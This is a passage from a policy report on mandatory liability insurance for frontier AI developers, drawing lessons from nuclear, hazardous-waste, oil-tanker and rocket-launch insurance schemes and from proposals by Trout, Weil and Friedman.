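| Surcharge | $0.8 billion | Nothing | $0.8 billion |
| Left for Congress to consider | No set amount | Nothing | $40.5 billion |

In the $10 billion case, dividing $9.5 billion among 95 reactors gives $100 million each, so a company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion. It would pay over five years, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. The first four payments would total $98.9 million per reactor, and a small fifth payment would cover the rest. In the first year, the operators together would pay about $2.3 billion.

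Insurers would therefore pay 5% of the loss, and the operators would pay the rest. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay $100 million, or 1% of the loss, the same as the owner of any other reactor. It would also lose the plant and have to clean up the site, which would probably matter much more to it than its share of the public's claims.

The yearly limit delays payments to victims, but it also protects the operators. Arceneaux and colleagues tested the 2018 accounts of a sample of nuclear companies and found that the companies could afford yearly payments of between $20 million and $50 million per reactor. Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. If operators defaulted, ANI would advance up to $30 million for one accident and then recover it from them, so the insurers cover very little of the second layer themselves.

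### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

The worst US nuclear accident drew on only the first layer of cover. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million of cover available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The insurance pools later settled a class action over residents' economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

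The pools paid about $71 million in total, half the available cover. Of that, $42 million was compensation and $29 million was legal and other claims expenses. Insurers then raised the limit to $160 million and increased prices modestly.

The insurance pools responded quickly to the Three Mile Island accident and stayed in business, which is good evidence that insurers can handle a moderate loss in a field with little claims history. Cleaning up the reactor cost far more than the liability claims, about $973 million over 12 years, and liability insurance did not cover it. The NRC later required operators to carry property insurance for such cleanups, now at least $1.06 billion per site. Because the accident caused no detectable health effects, it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a disaster like Fukushima, where damage exceeded $200 billion. The US scheme's $16.3 billion would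 cover about 8% of that.

### How American Nuclear Insurers sets a price

The annual premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. Insurers have suggested rates of 6% to 10% for AI developers, about 27 to 45 times as high. ANI's underwriters rely mainly on judgment because there have been too few losses to estimate the risk statistically. They consider the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually affect the premium most, because a large reactor near a city could do more damage than a small one in the countryside.

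ANI's staff engineers inspect the plants and review operating problems and planned modifications. They supply information for an engineering rating factor, which gives each reactor a premium discount or surcharge based on how it performs compared with the others that ANI insures.

The discount is probably too small to influence an operator much. Suppose it came to 20% of a $1.1 million premium, or $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so a six-hour shutdown would lose the operator more revenue than the discount saves in a year. Inspections may still matter if the engineers find faults that the operator has missed and wants to fix.

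ANI has a better way to deal with premiums that can't be checked against past claims. It puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve that can pay only claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years it returns part of the money, depending on the industry's losses. The refund in 2018 was 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. On a $1.1 million premium, $825,000 would go into the reserve and a 92% refund would return $759,000, leaving a net cost of $341,000. Insurers keep the investment income in the meantime, which Arceneaux and colleagues say provides around half of their earnings from these risks.

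An AI insurer could copy this arrangement. A developer paying $30 million a year for $300 million of cover would put $22.5 million into the reserve, and might get most of it back if the risk proved smaller than the insurer had feared. The insurer could then charge a cautiously high premium without keeping all of the excess. However, the refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so a careful developer would get no larger a share than a careless one. The refund would also arrive ten years later, long after the developer had replaced the models the insurer examined.

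### Whether the insurer makes reactors safer

*Engineering for Safety*, by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), describes inspections throughout a plant's design, construction and operation, with recommendations for making accidents less likely and less damaging. The work is real and specialized. An ANI engineering director described 15 years of engineering and fire-protection work at ANI in an interview by the broker Willis Towers Watson (2026). But ANI is describing its own services, and it also supplied much of the account of nuclear insurance in the study by Arceneaux and colleagues.

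ANI's effect on safety is hard to separate from that of the other inspectors. The NRC sets safety rules and can refuse a license. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created after Three Mile Island, sends experts to inspect plants and spreads good practice among operators. ANI says that its inspections supplement both. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel 2023) traces nuclear insurance and its effect on safety through the original law and its renewals. This kind of history can explain how insurers influence operators, but the effect on safety is hard to measure because no comparable group of US power reactors has operated without the insurance.

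Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* cites more specific evidence about INPO, which research by Joseph Rees found very effective. In one case, after a power company ignored its warnings, INPO sent them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. That is much stronger pressure than a $220,000 surcharge. Insurance contributes indirectly, since NEIL requires its members to join INPO. This supports Trout's hope that a mutual could strengthen peer review, but it does not show that ANI's premiums or inspections prevented accidents.

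The timing is another reason to give ANI less of the credit. Nuclear insurers had been selling compulsory cover for two decades by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO and many new NRC requirements followed the accident, and they are more likely than insurance alone to explain the improvements since then.

### Trout's 2024 plan for critical AI occurrences

Trout's first plan for AI, published a year before his $2 billion mandate, closely follows the nuclear law. In 1966 Congress added a rule to that law for severe releases of radiation. Once the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up most of its legal defenses. Victims must still prove their injury or damage, its cost, and that the radioactive material caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

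Trout would apply a similar rule to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be strict, exclusive and limited.

Suppose a model blacks out a region while running in a rented data center, through an app that another company built. Residents might sue the developer, the app company and the data center's owner, and the same insurer might have sold policies to all three. Exclusive liability would send every claim to the developer, so insurers could commit all their capacity to one policy instead of holding some back for the others. But the app company would have less reason to be careful. Trout replies that the businesses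 running AI systems can do less to prevent harm as the systems become more autonomous. This argument is convincing when a model escapes from the developer's servers, but less so when the app company connected it to grid controls without any human check.

Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could be expected to pay. He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. The second claim is a guess about how developers would respond. His cap also departs from the nuclear model, where the cap equals the money in the layers of cover. With a $200 billion cap and a $2 billion policy, victims would depend on the developer's own assets for the other $198 billion.

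Insurance would also address the winner's curse. The winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize, and similarly, the developers who move fastest may be those who most underestimate the danger. They would have to pay the premium even if they underestimated the danger, although it might be too small to slow the richest of them.

Trout expects insurers to model how accidents could happen, inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. As in his later plan, he expects them to pool their capacity, which would remove competition among them. The example of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) supports his prediction about pooling and inspections. There is weaker evidence on how much these practices improve safety. Trout does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

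### Friedman's shared liability

The nuclear industry's second layer of cover raises 30 times as much as its insurance policy, because operators must help pay for each other's accidents. Benjamin Gil Friedman, then a law student, proposed something similar for AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman took the idea from state guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers pay the claims a bankrupt one owed.

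| | Nuclear retrospective premiums | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| When the others pay | After the site's $500 million policy runs out | By default, after the responsible developer can pay no more |
| How they divide the bill | Equally, per reactor | According to each developer's estimated riskiness |
| What the responsible company pays | The same per reactor as everyone else | Everything it can |
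| Most the others can owe | $165.9 million per reactor, with the surcharge | The whole excess |

Suppose one of six developers causes a $100 billion loss and can pay $40 billion. The other five owe the remaining $60 billion, and a rival with a 35% share of that owes $21 billion. If the yearly chance of this loss is 0.1%, that rival's expected bill is $21 million a year. Halving the chance would save that rival $10.5 million a year, the five rivals together $30 million, and the risky developer $20 million. The six developers together would then have as much reason to prevent the loss as society does.

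Friedman hopes this would lead developers to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and form mutuals. Nuclear operators have done much of this. But AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so inspecting a rival would be harder. Companies might also use a safety agreement to restrict competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust review, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

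Friedman would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power, number of model parameters and revenue from AI. These mainly reflect scale, so, like crude cyber premiums, they would not reward a developer for taking more care. His plan would reward safety better if the formula included inspection results, but someone would have to carry out the inspections and settle disputes about them.

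Friedman's default rule largely avoids encouraging developers to take risks at their rivals' expense, because the responsible developer must pay all it can before the others owe anything. He adds that his plan would move the cost of any remaining recklessness from victims to rivals, who can do something about it. He also considers starting the shared payments earlier to save a company close to a safety breakthrough. That exception seems risky, since every failing developer would claim to qualify. To discourage such claims, Friedman would treat the payments as loans or deny the company government grants and legal safe harbors.

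The larger problem is that the other developers might be unable to pay, because their share could come due just as their own value collapsed. A mutual that collects money from its members after a loss has the same weakness. Any unpaid share would fall on the remaining developers or on the victims. Nuclear operators owe at most a fixed amount, spread over several years, and can usually keep selling electricity from their other plants. A similar limit would make Friedman's plan more dependable but would leave victims unprotected against losses above it.

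### How closely AI resembles nuclear power

Although AI has far fewer operators than nuclear power, six developers could match the nuclear industry's $15 billion second layer by pledging $2.5 billion each, about 2% of Anthropic's reported cash. But each pledge would be a large part of the total, so one bankruptcy would shrink the AI fund by 17%, whereas the nuclear fund shrinks by about 1% when one of 95 reactors closes. To cover a $1 trillion loss, each of the six developers would have to pledge $167 billion.

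Nuclear damage is easier to estimate than damage from AI because it has physical limits. For some smaller reactors, the regulations require $185 of cover for each kilowatt of heat output, multiplied by up to two depending on how many people live nearby. The population count covers a circle whose radius in miles equals the square root of the output in megawatts. A 100-megawatt reactor therefore has a 10-mile circle and a base requirement of $18.5 million. Estimates of nuclear damage can still be far too low, as Fukushima showed, but the fuel stays in a known place. A stolen AI model can run on computers around the world, and nobody can calculate from its size how far the harm would spread.

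Reactors also change slowly, so an insurer can inspect the same machine for decades and compare it with others of similar design. New types are harder to insure. *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (Rispoli, 2026) notes that the existing rules suit large conventional reactors, and warns that builders of smaller ones need to approach insurers early because insurance capacity is limited. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so an AI insurer would face the problem of a new design almost continuously.

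The biggest practical difference between nuclear power and frontier AI is probably the regulator. Insurance is a condition of a nuclear license, and the NRC can enforce it by withholding permission to operate. The NRC also decides which accidents trigger strict liability and collects reports of problems that never become claims. ANI's inspectors add to this work. Frontier developers in the United States have no comparable federal license, so an AI mandate would need an official body to define a critical occurrence, check the policies and stop an uninsured training run. Insurers might also have to work out the safety standards themselves, which nuclear insurers have never had to do alone.

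## Waste sites and oil tankers: when insurers refused required cover

Unlike the nuclear law, two later American mandates set the required cover without regard to what insurers would sell, and insurers then refused to provide it. Most of the country's hazardous-waste land disposal sites lost the right to operate, partly for lack of insurance, while oil tankers kept sailing.

### What waste sites had to prove by November 1985

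In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring companies that handled hazardous waste to show that they could pay the people they harmed. Each company needed $1 million per sudden accident, such as an exploding tank, and $2 million per year. Companies that put waste in landfills or open ponds needed a further $3 million per case of gradual pollution, such as chemicals seeping into wells, and $6 million per year. A company could buy insurance, pass a test of its own assets, or combine the two.

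The largest companies had until January 1983 to prove that they had cover for gradual pollution, and the smallest had until January 1985. Existing sites were still operating on temporary permission because EPA had been slow to issue full permits. In 1984 Congress gave owners of land disposal sites until November 8, 1985 to apply for a full permit and certify that the site met the rules on financial security and on monitoring groundwater for leaks. Any site whose owner did not do both had to stop taking waste and close.

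By then the insurance was disappearing. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed the sites for GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988). The sites reported this cover for gradual pollution:

| | 1982 | 1984 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| Policies | 14 | 76 | 17 |
| Total yearly cover | $232 million | $1,394 million | $212 million |
| Median price per $1,000 of cover | $1.20 | $2.70 | $13.17 |

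One insurer wrote 20 of these policies in 1985 and one in 1986. Other insurers insured only four of the 19 customers it dropped.

The price rose elevenfold, but only to 1.3% of the policy limit, or about $79,000 a year for the required $6 million of cover. At the 6% to 10% that insurers suggested to Trout for AI developers, the same cover would have cost $360,000 to $600,000 a year. The main obstacle for waste companies was therefore finding an insurer at all, although the survey included prices only for policies that companies bought. Companies still running sites rated the difficulty of getting adequate insurance at 4.2 on a scale where 5 meant unobtainable.

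### Why insurers left

Insurers blamed the courts. Their general liability policies covered pollution only if it was "sudden and accidental", but in 1982 a New Jersey court ordered an insurer to defend a town whose landfill had slowly contaminated 97 wells. The Superfund law of 1980 also let the government make one company pay for cleaning up a site that many companies had used, so an insurer that had carefully inspected its own customer could still end up paying for other companies' pollution.

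GAO thought the insurers' finances mattered too. When interest rates were high, insurers had sold policies too cheaply to collect premiums and invest them. Once investment profits shrank, they dropped the risks they were least confident about. In January 1984 a leading London pool of reinsurers stopped accepting pollution risks, and several insurers that depended on reinsurance withdrew or cut their cover. One company told EPA that a premium of about $99,000 had bought it $20 million of yearly cover, but only $6 million a year later.

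Nobody could say whether insurers were justified in withdrawing pollution cover. According to GAO's *Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987), 76 insurers closed 382 pollution claims in 1985. Half of the 200 claims with cost details cost $5,000 or less, but about 11,900 claims were still open, and insurers expected these to be much more expensive. Only one of the insurance executives GAO interviewed for its 1988 study could produce a loss history for pollution alone.

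### How many sites closed for lack of insurance

According to GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987), 543 of 1,538 land disposal sites met the deadline and 995 did not. GAO's *Limited Progress in Closing and Cleaning Up Contaminated Facilities* (1991) attributes 837 closures to the deadline. The two counts may differ partly because EPA's offices kept inconsistent records. By either count, more than half of the sites lost the right to take waste.

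Some of these sites may have had little business to lose. GAO surveyed every registered land disposal site not owned by the federal government, and only about half of those that replied had disposed of any hazardous waste on land between 1982 and 1986. About a third of the sites that had done so had since left the business. GAO asked the owners of those sites to rate possible reasons for leaving from 0 (unimportant) to 2 (very important). It classed companies with sales of up to $50 million as small.

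| Reason for stopping | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Could not find an insurer | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Could not meet the rule with their own assets | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Could not afford the premium | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Could not meet the groundwater monitoring rule | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Wanted to avoid regulation under the waste law | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Insurance mattered much more than monitoring to small companies, while the wish to escape the whole body of regulation mattered most to large ones. But small companies left the business at nearly the same rate as large ones. If lack of insurance had been the main cause of the closures, small companies should have left at a much higher rate, since they were less able to rely on their own assets. Some small sites probably closed because they lacked insurance, while many others would have closed anyway. The survey can't show how many closed for lack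 of insurance, and no one seems to have separated those closures from the others among the 995 sites.

The two rules also overlapped, because leaking sites were hard to insure. T & S Brass, a South Carolina maker of plumbing fixtures, kept its metal-plating waste in a pond. In February 1985, its broker warned that the company would not get insurance for gradual pollution. The company applied only after the deadline, used the pond for another 194 days, and then argued in court that compliance had been impossible.

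The judge rejected the argument, as Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. T & S Brass and Bronze Works, Inc* (1988) reports. Similar sites had been able to get cover. T & S could not because its groundwater was contaminated, and the contamination had gone unnoticed because the company had ignored the monitoring rules for five years. The judge added that T & S could have complied by closing the pond, even if that had meant closing the business. He fined the company $1,000 a day, for a total of $194,000.

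In GAO's survey, T & S might truthfully have said that it could not find an insurer, but the insurers were reacting to a real leak. The mandate also banned less than it seemed to, since T & S replaced the pond with an above-ground tank that was not subject to the same rules. A frontier developer that could not insure a training run would have no such easy substitute, although it might train a smaller model below the legal threshold.

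### EPA's relief came too late

Three months before the deadline, EPA published a notice, *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1985), asking for comments on what to do. In EPA's view, the rule had succeeded if a badly run site closed because its danger made insurance unaffordable. But the agency might need to reconsider if a safe site that obeyed every other rule closed because no one would insure it at a reasonable price. It could keep the rule, lower the required amounts, accept other kinds of security, grant waivers or suspend the requirement.

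EPA saw several problems with granting waivers to safe sites that couldn't get insurance. Companies with waivers would have lower costs than competitors that had bought insurance. Widespread waivers would also reduce demand for insurance, which might discourage insurers from coming back. To exclude dangerous sites, EPA would have had to judge for itself which sites were insurable, as insurers normally do.

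EPA had meant to choose an option by the deadline but acted eight months late, agreeing in July 1986 to accept a guarantee from a parent company that could pass the asset test. Some commenters wanted relief for sites that could have used such a guarantee in November. EPA replied in *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1986) that it had no power to restore permission those sites had already lost. It did not accept letters of credit, surety bonds, trust funds or guarantees from other companies until October 1988, under *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1988). EPA kept the required amounts the same throughout.

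The asset test did more to keep sites open. In 1984 about two-thirds of the companies in GAO's survey used insurance, either alone or together with the test. By 1986 only 42% did, and most relied on their own assets alone. These companies probably had the money they promised, but no outside insurer had a reason to inspect their sites.

Eight companies met the rule with "fronting" policies, whose deductible was as large as the cover. The insurer promised to pay victims, then protected itself with a letter of credit from the customer's bank. Victims had a reliable source of payment, but the insurer risked almost nothing, so it had little reason to care how the site was run.

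The ban was hard to enforce. GAO found that 23 of the 133 uncertified sites it examined had kept operating illegally. Of the 1,128 land disposal sites that were closing by February 1991, only 337 had finished closing. The others might still leak, and some of their owners had gone bankrupt. Stopping an uninsured AI developer would leave a similar problem, because its existing models would still need protection from theft after the company had lost its income.

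### The tanker guarantees of 1994

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and Exxon spent about $2 billion on the cleanup. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A large tanker's owner became liable for up to $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume), eight times the previous federal limit, and for more if the spill resulted from gross negligence or a broken safety rule. The owner also had to prove it could pay up to the basic limit. The guarantee also had to include a smaller sum for other hazardous substances, so a tanker of 100,000 gross tons needed a total of $150 million.

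Nearly all shipowners already had insurance through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutuals that cover liability for spills and collisions. At the time, the clubs offered $500 million of cover per spill. But they refused to sign the new guarantees, though they had signed smaller ones under the earlier law.

The clubs objected most to direct claims. A club normally repays an owner who has already paid the victims, and it can refuse if the owner has broken the club's rules, for example by sending out an unseaworthy ship. The 1990 law let victims sue the guarantor directly. The guarantor could avoid paying by using any defense the owner had or by showing that the owner had caused the spill through willful misconduct, but not by showing that the owner had broken the terms of the policy. The clubs also feared that American courts would find ways to make them pay more than they had promised.

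The Coast Guard published its rules in July 1994 and gave tankers until December 28 to comply. Shipping companies warned that oil deliveries to the United States might stop. But before the deadline, two new specialist companies in Bermuda, Shoreline and First Line, began selling the guarantees. Large oil companies could also qualify using their own American assets. The deadline passed without serious disruption.

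The new guarantors did not have to replace the clubs' capital. They relied on shipowners to keep their club cover, which would normally pay for a spill, and on reinsurance for part of the remaining risk. A guarantor would lose money mainly when a club had grounds to refuse a claim and the owner could not pay either. Suppose a tanker has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $150 million spill, and its club would refuse to pay for one such spill in 50. The expected loss is $150,000 a year, but the guarantor's share is only $3,000.

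The guarantors therefore gave victims another promise of payment but probably added little money. They also had little reason to inspect ships closely, since the clubs and the Coast Guard already did so. The arrangement was still useful, because a victim no longer had to worry about a dispute between an owner and its club.

If insurers were willing to cover frontier AI developers but objected to direct claims, a mandate could similarly let a separate guarantor take on that part of the risk. But the tanker guarantors succeeded because each ship already had $500 million of insurance. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of insurance, so a company that guaranteed $2 billion for it would have to find most of the capital itself.

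### Iranian oil in 2012 and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Governments can also use the need for insurance to restrict another country's trade. In July 2012 the European Union barred its insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil. Most of the world's tankers depended on P&I clubs with strong ties to Europe. CSIS credits the loss of cover with the fall in Iran's exports, but it explains only part of the fall, because European countries stopped buying Iranian oil in the same month and the United States was pressing other customers to buy less.

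Japan's parliament agreed to guarantee up to $7.6 billion of liability for each tanker bringing Iranian crude to the country, and imports continued at a lower level. The guarantee replaced cover that other governments had taken away, but did not make the ships any safer.

During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on March 5. CSIS calls this a major reason why shipowners stopped using the strait. However, Iran was threatening ships with missiles, drones and mines, so many owners would have stayed away even with insurance. The insurers were responding to an obvious danger, whereas in 2012 they had responded to a political decision about who could trade with Iran.

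### Whether a halt would mean that the mandate worked

Supporters of an AI insurance mandate disagree about what it would mean if the requirement forced a developer to stop. Weil says that if a developer slows down or changes direction because it can't afford its premium, that is "the system working". He points out that companies able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums in proportion to the risks they create. Trout calls a complete halt because developers can't get cover a "pyrrhic victory", since the specialist insurer he wants would then have no developers left to inspect.

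Gregory Allen of CSIS is mainly concerned with companies that use AI, but his warning that uninsurable activities are "effectively prohibited" applies more strongly to developers that are legally required to carry insurance. CSIS also notes that insurers are not democratically accountable and don't have to consider anything beyond their own losses. Under a mandate, insurers could stop a training run without holding a hearing, publishing their reasons or weighing what the public might gain from the model.

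These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Weil describes a high price and Trout describes a refusal to insure. Even a high price is useful only if it rises with the risk. Suppose two developers each need $300 million of cover for a project that earns $20 million a year before the premium. The first has a 1% yearly chance of a full loss, and the second has a 10% chance. An insurer that can tell them apart might charge each one twice its expected loss.

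| | Safer project | Riskier project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $3 million | $30 million |
| Premium from an insurer that can tell them apart | $6 million | $60 million |
| Result | Continues | Stops |
| Premium of 8% from an insurer that cannot | $24 million | $24 million |
| Result | Stops | Stops |

An insurer that can tell the two projects' risks apart stops only the one whose expected harm exceeds its earnings, while an insurer that can't stops both, and the safer developer gains nothing from being careful. That developer could invite an inspection, as Weil suggests, but this helps only if the insurer can tell which safeguards matter and still has capital to commit. After a bad hurricane season in Florida, for example, reinsurers might cut their cover for AI developers even though the models had not changed.

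Stopping the safer project could still be right, even if it happened for the wrong reason, because the table ignores losses above $300 million. If the project also had a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, its expected harm would be $100 million a year higher, and stopping it would be sensible. With a one-in-a-million chance, the increase would be only $1 million a year, and stopping it would be a mistake. An insurer's refusal doesn't show which estimate is right, because the insurer would pay the same $300 million in either case.

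People who think frontier development is too dangerous to continue may welcome a refusal whatever its cause. But their argument supports a pause, which a legislature can vote on openly, deciding how long it should last and what would end it. A ban that depends on insurers refusing cover could end as soon as interest rates rose and insurers wanted premiums to invest, which is roughly why pollution cover was so cheap in the early 1980s.

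If insurers offer safer AI developers better terms and refuse only those that fail particular tests, the refusals probably reflect danger. If they refuse everyone, or sell every developer $300 million of cover but none $2 billion, the more likely causes are ignorance of the risk and a shortage of capital. In 1986 insurers refused clean waste sites as well as leaking ones, although the few insurers that stayed in the market relied heavily on inspections.

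### The rules that decide who has to stop

The details of each insurance mandate affected what happened to the waste sites and the tankers at least as much as insurers' reluctance did.

| Rule | Waste sites | Tankers | A $2 billion AI mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required amount | The same for large and small companies | Rose with the size of the ship | About four times what Trout thinks insurers would sell |
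| Other security | Mostly accepted after the deadline | Accepted before the deadline | Rich developers could set aside cash |
| Self-insurance | Kept many large companies open | Available to large oil companies | Would free the richest developers from insuring |
| Phase-in | Largest companies first | Tankers before most other ships | Could follow the growth of the market |
| Fallback | None | New private guarantors | A compulsory pool or the state |

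Insurers may refuse to sell cover even when the limit is low. They refused to sell waste companies $6 million of cover, a tiny sum for the insurance industry, because they were wary of the risk. A high limit makes cover harder to get because more insurers have to agree to provide it.

If cover were scarce, the rules on self-insurance would largely determine which developers had to stop. If the law let developers show sufficient assets instead of buying insurance, large ones such as Anthropic, which has $131 billion of cash, could easily qualify, but the mandate would in effect ban small ones. If the law accepted only insurance, as Trout prefers, all developers would have to stop until someone created the mutual or pool he wants.

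Developers could also use trust funds or letters of credit instead of insurance. Anthropic could put $2 billion in a trust for victims, using about 1.5% of its cash. A bank might charge a rich developer 1% a year, or $20 million, for a $2 billion letter of credit, whereas an insurance policy at 6% to 10% would cost $120 million to $200 million. Most developers would choose the bank, which would examine their finances but not their AI models. These alternatives reduce the danger that insurers' refusal to provide cover becomes an accidental ban, but they also remove outside inspection, which is the main reason to make a rich developer insure.

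Fronting would have the same effect, but less visibly. A highly rated insurer could sell a developer a $2 billion policy with a $2 billion deductible, secured by the developer's bank. Trout's ban on pure captives would not prevent this, because the insurer would be a separate company. The law would also have to limit the deductible and require the insurer to keep a real share of the loss.

Giving companies more time to buy insurance can hurt them if the market shrinks while they wait. EPA gave small waste companies two more years than large ones, but the market for pollution insurance peaked in 1984 and was collapsing by the time their deadline arrived. Large companies had to buy early, when insurers were eager to sell. A phase-in for AI would be safer if each increase in the required amount depended on how much cover insurers were offering.

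Waivers bring back a problem that Weil's plan is supposed to avoid. Before granting one, an official must decide whether a developer lacks cover because it is dangerous or because the market has failed. To make that decision, the government would need its own experts or access to the insurers' inspection reports.

A fallback insurer could prevent a halt that has nothing to do with safety, but only if it were ready to sell cover on the day the duty began. EPA's alternatives to insurance were not ready in time. The insurer would also need the right to refuse some developers. If it had to accept everyone, it would save safe developers from an accidental ban, but it would also have to cover dangerous ones and could discourage them only through the price.

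## Rocket launches: insurance as a condition of each licence

Before a private rocket launch in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates how much damage the rocket might do to outsiders, and the operator must show that it can pay that sum. This rule is among the closest existing mandates to one that would make an AI developer insure before each dangerous step. The launch rules would lower the required amount if most insurers stopped selling the cover, whereas EPA kept its required amounts unchanged after that happened.

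### What an operator must show before it flies

Congress created the scheme in 1988. One reason, according to Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), was that the United States had signed treaties that make a country liable for damage its launches do to other countries. The current rules, in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, set out this procedure:

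1. The operator sends FAA the details of the rocket and its route. FAA then has 90 days to calculate the maximum probable loss.
2. The operator buys liability insurance for that amount, up to a ceiling of $500 million. If the world's insurers won't sell that much at a reasonable cost, the ceiling drops to what they will sell.
3. The operator proves that it has the insurance at least 30 days before the launch. It can use other security, such as money in escrow, if it sends the proof 60 days ahead.
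4. The operator, its customers, the contractors and the government waive claims against one another.

A separate policy, of up to $100 million, covers government property at the launch site.

Because of the waivers, the owner of a $200 million satellite cannot sue the rocket company if the rocket explodes, so the liability policy is available for outsiders, such as a family whose house is hit by debris. A similar waiver between AI developers and their business customers would stop the claims of thousands of customers from using up a policy meant for the public. But it would also cancel the indemnities customers now bargain for and give the developer less reason to protect those customers.

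The insurer cannot refuse a claim on the grounds that the operator broke a condition of the policy, or even never paid the premium. The tanker clubs would not agree to this, but space insurers do, probably because the FAA has already reviewed the rocket's safety and cover for an orbital launch usually ends about 30 days after liftoff.

The government may pay up to $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars, for claims that exceed the insurance. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) put this limit at $3.1 billion in 2017, and inflation has probably raised it to around $4 billion since. Congress must still approve the money, and the government will not pay for an operator's willful misconduct. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, requires the president to send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days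 after a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance. Oddly, it limits that plan to $1.5 billion without mentioning inflation.

Congress has extended this government layer nine times since 1999, and it now applies to any license whose complete application reaches the FAA by September 30, 2028. Any loss above the government layer falls on the operator or whoever else is liable.

### How FAA calculates the maximum probable loss

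The maximum probable loss is the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. For government property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. In a report to Congress, FAA (2021) explains that it finds this figure by simulating thousands of accidents on a computer, covering each way the rocket could fail at each moment of the flight. The simulation tracks every fragment to the ground and counts the people killed or seriously hurt, both outdoors and inside buildings. FAA then adds up the accidents' probabilities to get the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.

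The FAA then multiplies the number of casualties at the 1-in-10-million point by $3 million and adds 25% for property damage. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Casualties among outsiders | Chance per launch | Loss, including property |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 500,000 | $3.75 million |
| At least 3 | 1 in 1 million | $11.25 million |
| At least 8 | 1 in 10 million | $30 million |
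| At least 300 | 1 in 1 billion | $1.1 billion |

The operator of this rocket would need $30 million of cover. FAA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements as Determined by the Maximum Probable Loss (MPL) Process* (2016) lists the same amount for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket when it carried satellites toward high orbits from Cape Canaveral. For supply flights to the International Space Station, the same rocket at the same site needed $45 million. That would fit 12 casualties instead of eight, but these counts are guesses because the table gives only the totals. If a flight with $30 million of cover caused a $1 billion disaster, insurers would pay 3% of it and the government would pay the rest, if Congress agreed.

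Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, reaches the ceiling. FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) requires $48 million of cover for work on the ground and $500 million for the flight. The flight cover would pay for 133 casualties at $3.75 million each, but FAA may have calculated a higher loss. Once a rocket reaches the ceiling, the requirement no longer rises with the danger. The hazard area grew from 885 nautical miles long for Starship's eighth flight to 1,600 for its ninth, but the required cover was still $500 million, according to Zafar's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*.

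The simulations can include only the failures that engineers foresee, and an earlier Starship flight showed that even a rocket can fail in ways that surprise them. In April 2023 the foundation of the launch pad broke up during liftoff and threw out debris and sand. The rocket then left its planned path. Its safety system triggered the self-destruct, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to the FAA's letter to SpaceX (FAA, 2023). Residents of a nearby town reported broken windows and damaged cars, according to Taft's *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*. Claims for this damage would use very little of a $500 million policy.

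### What GAO found wrong with the method

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly criticized FAA's calculation. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reported that FAA had probably been overestimating the number of casualties because it relied on an unrealistic accident. FAA had also used the same figure of $3 million per casualty since 1988, which was probably too low.

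The FAA has corrected the errors that made the requirement too high, by adopting the simulations and cutting the addition for property damage from 50% to 25%. It has not changed the $3 million figure, although researchers it hired suggested roughly doubling it. Doubling it would raise the Falcon 9 requirement from $30 million to $60 million. Correcting only the errors that made the requirement too high has moved risk from the launch companies to the government.

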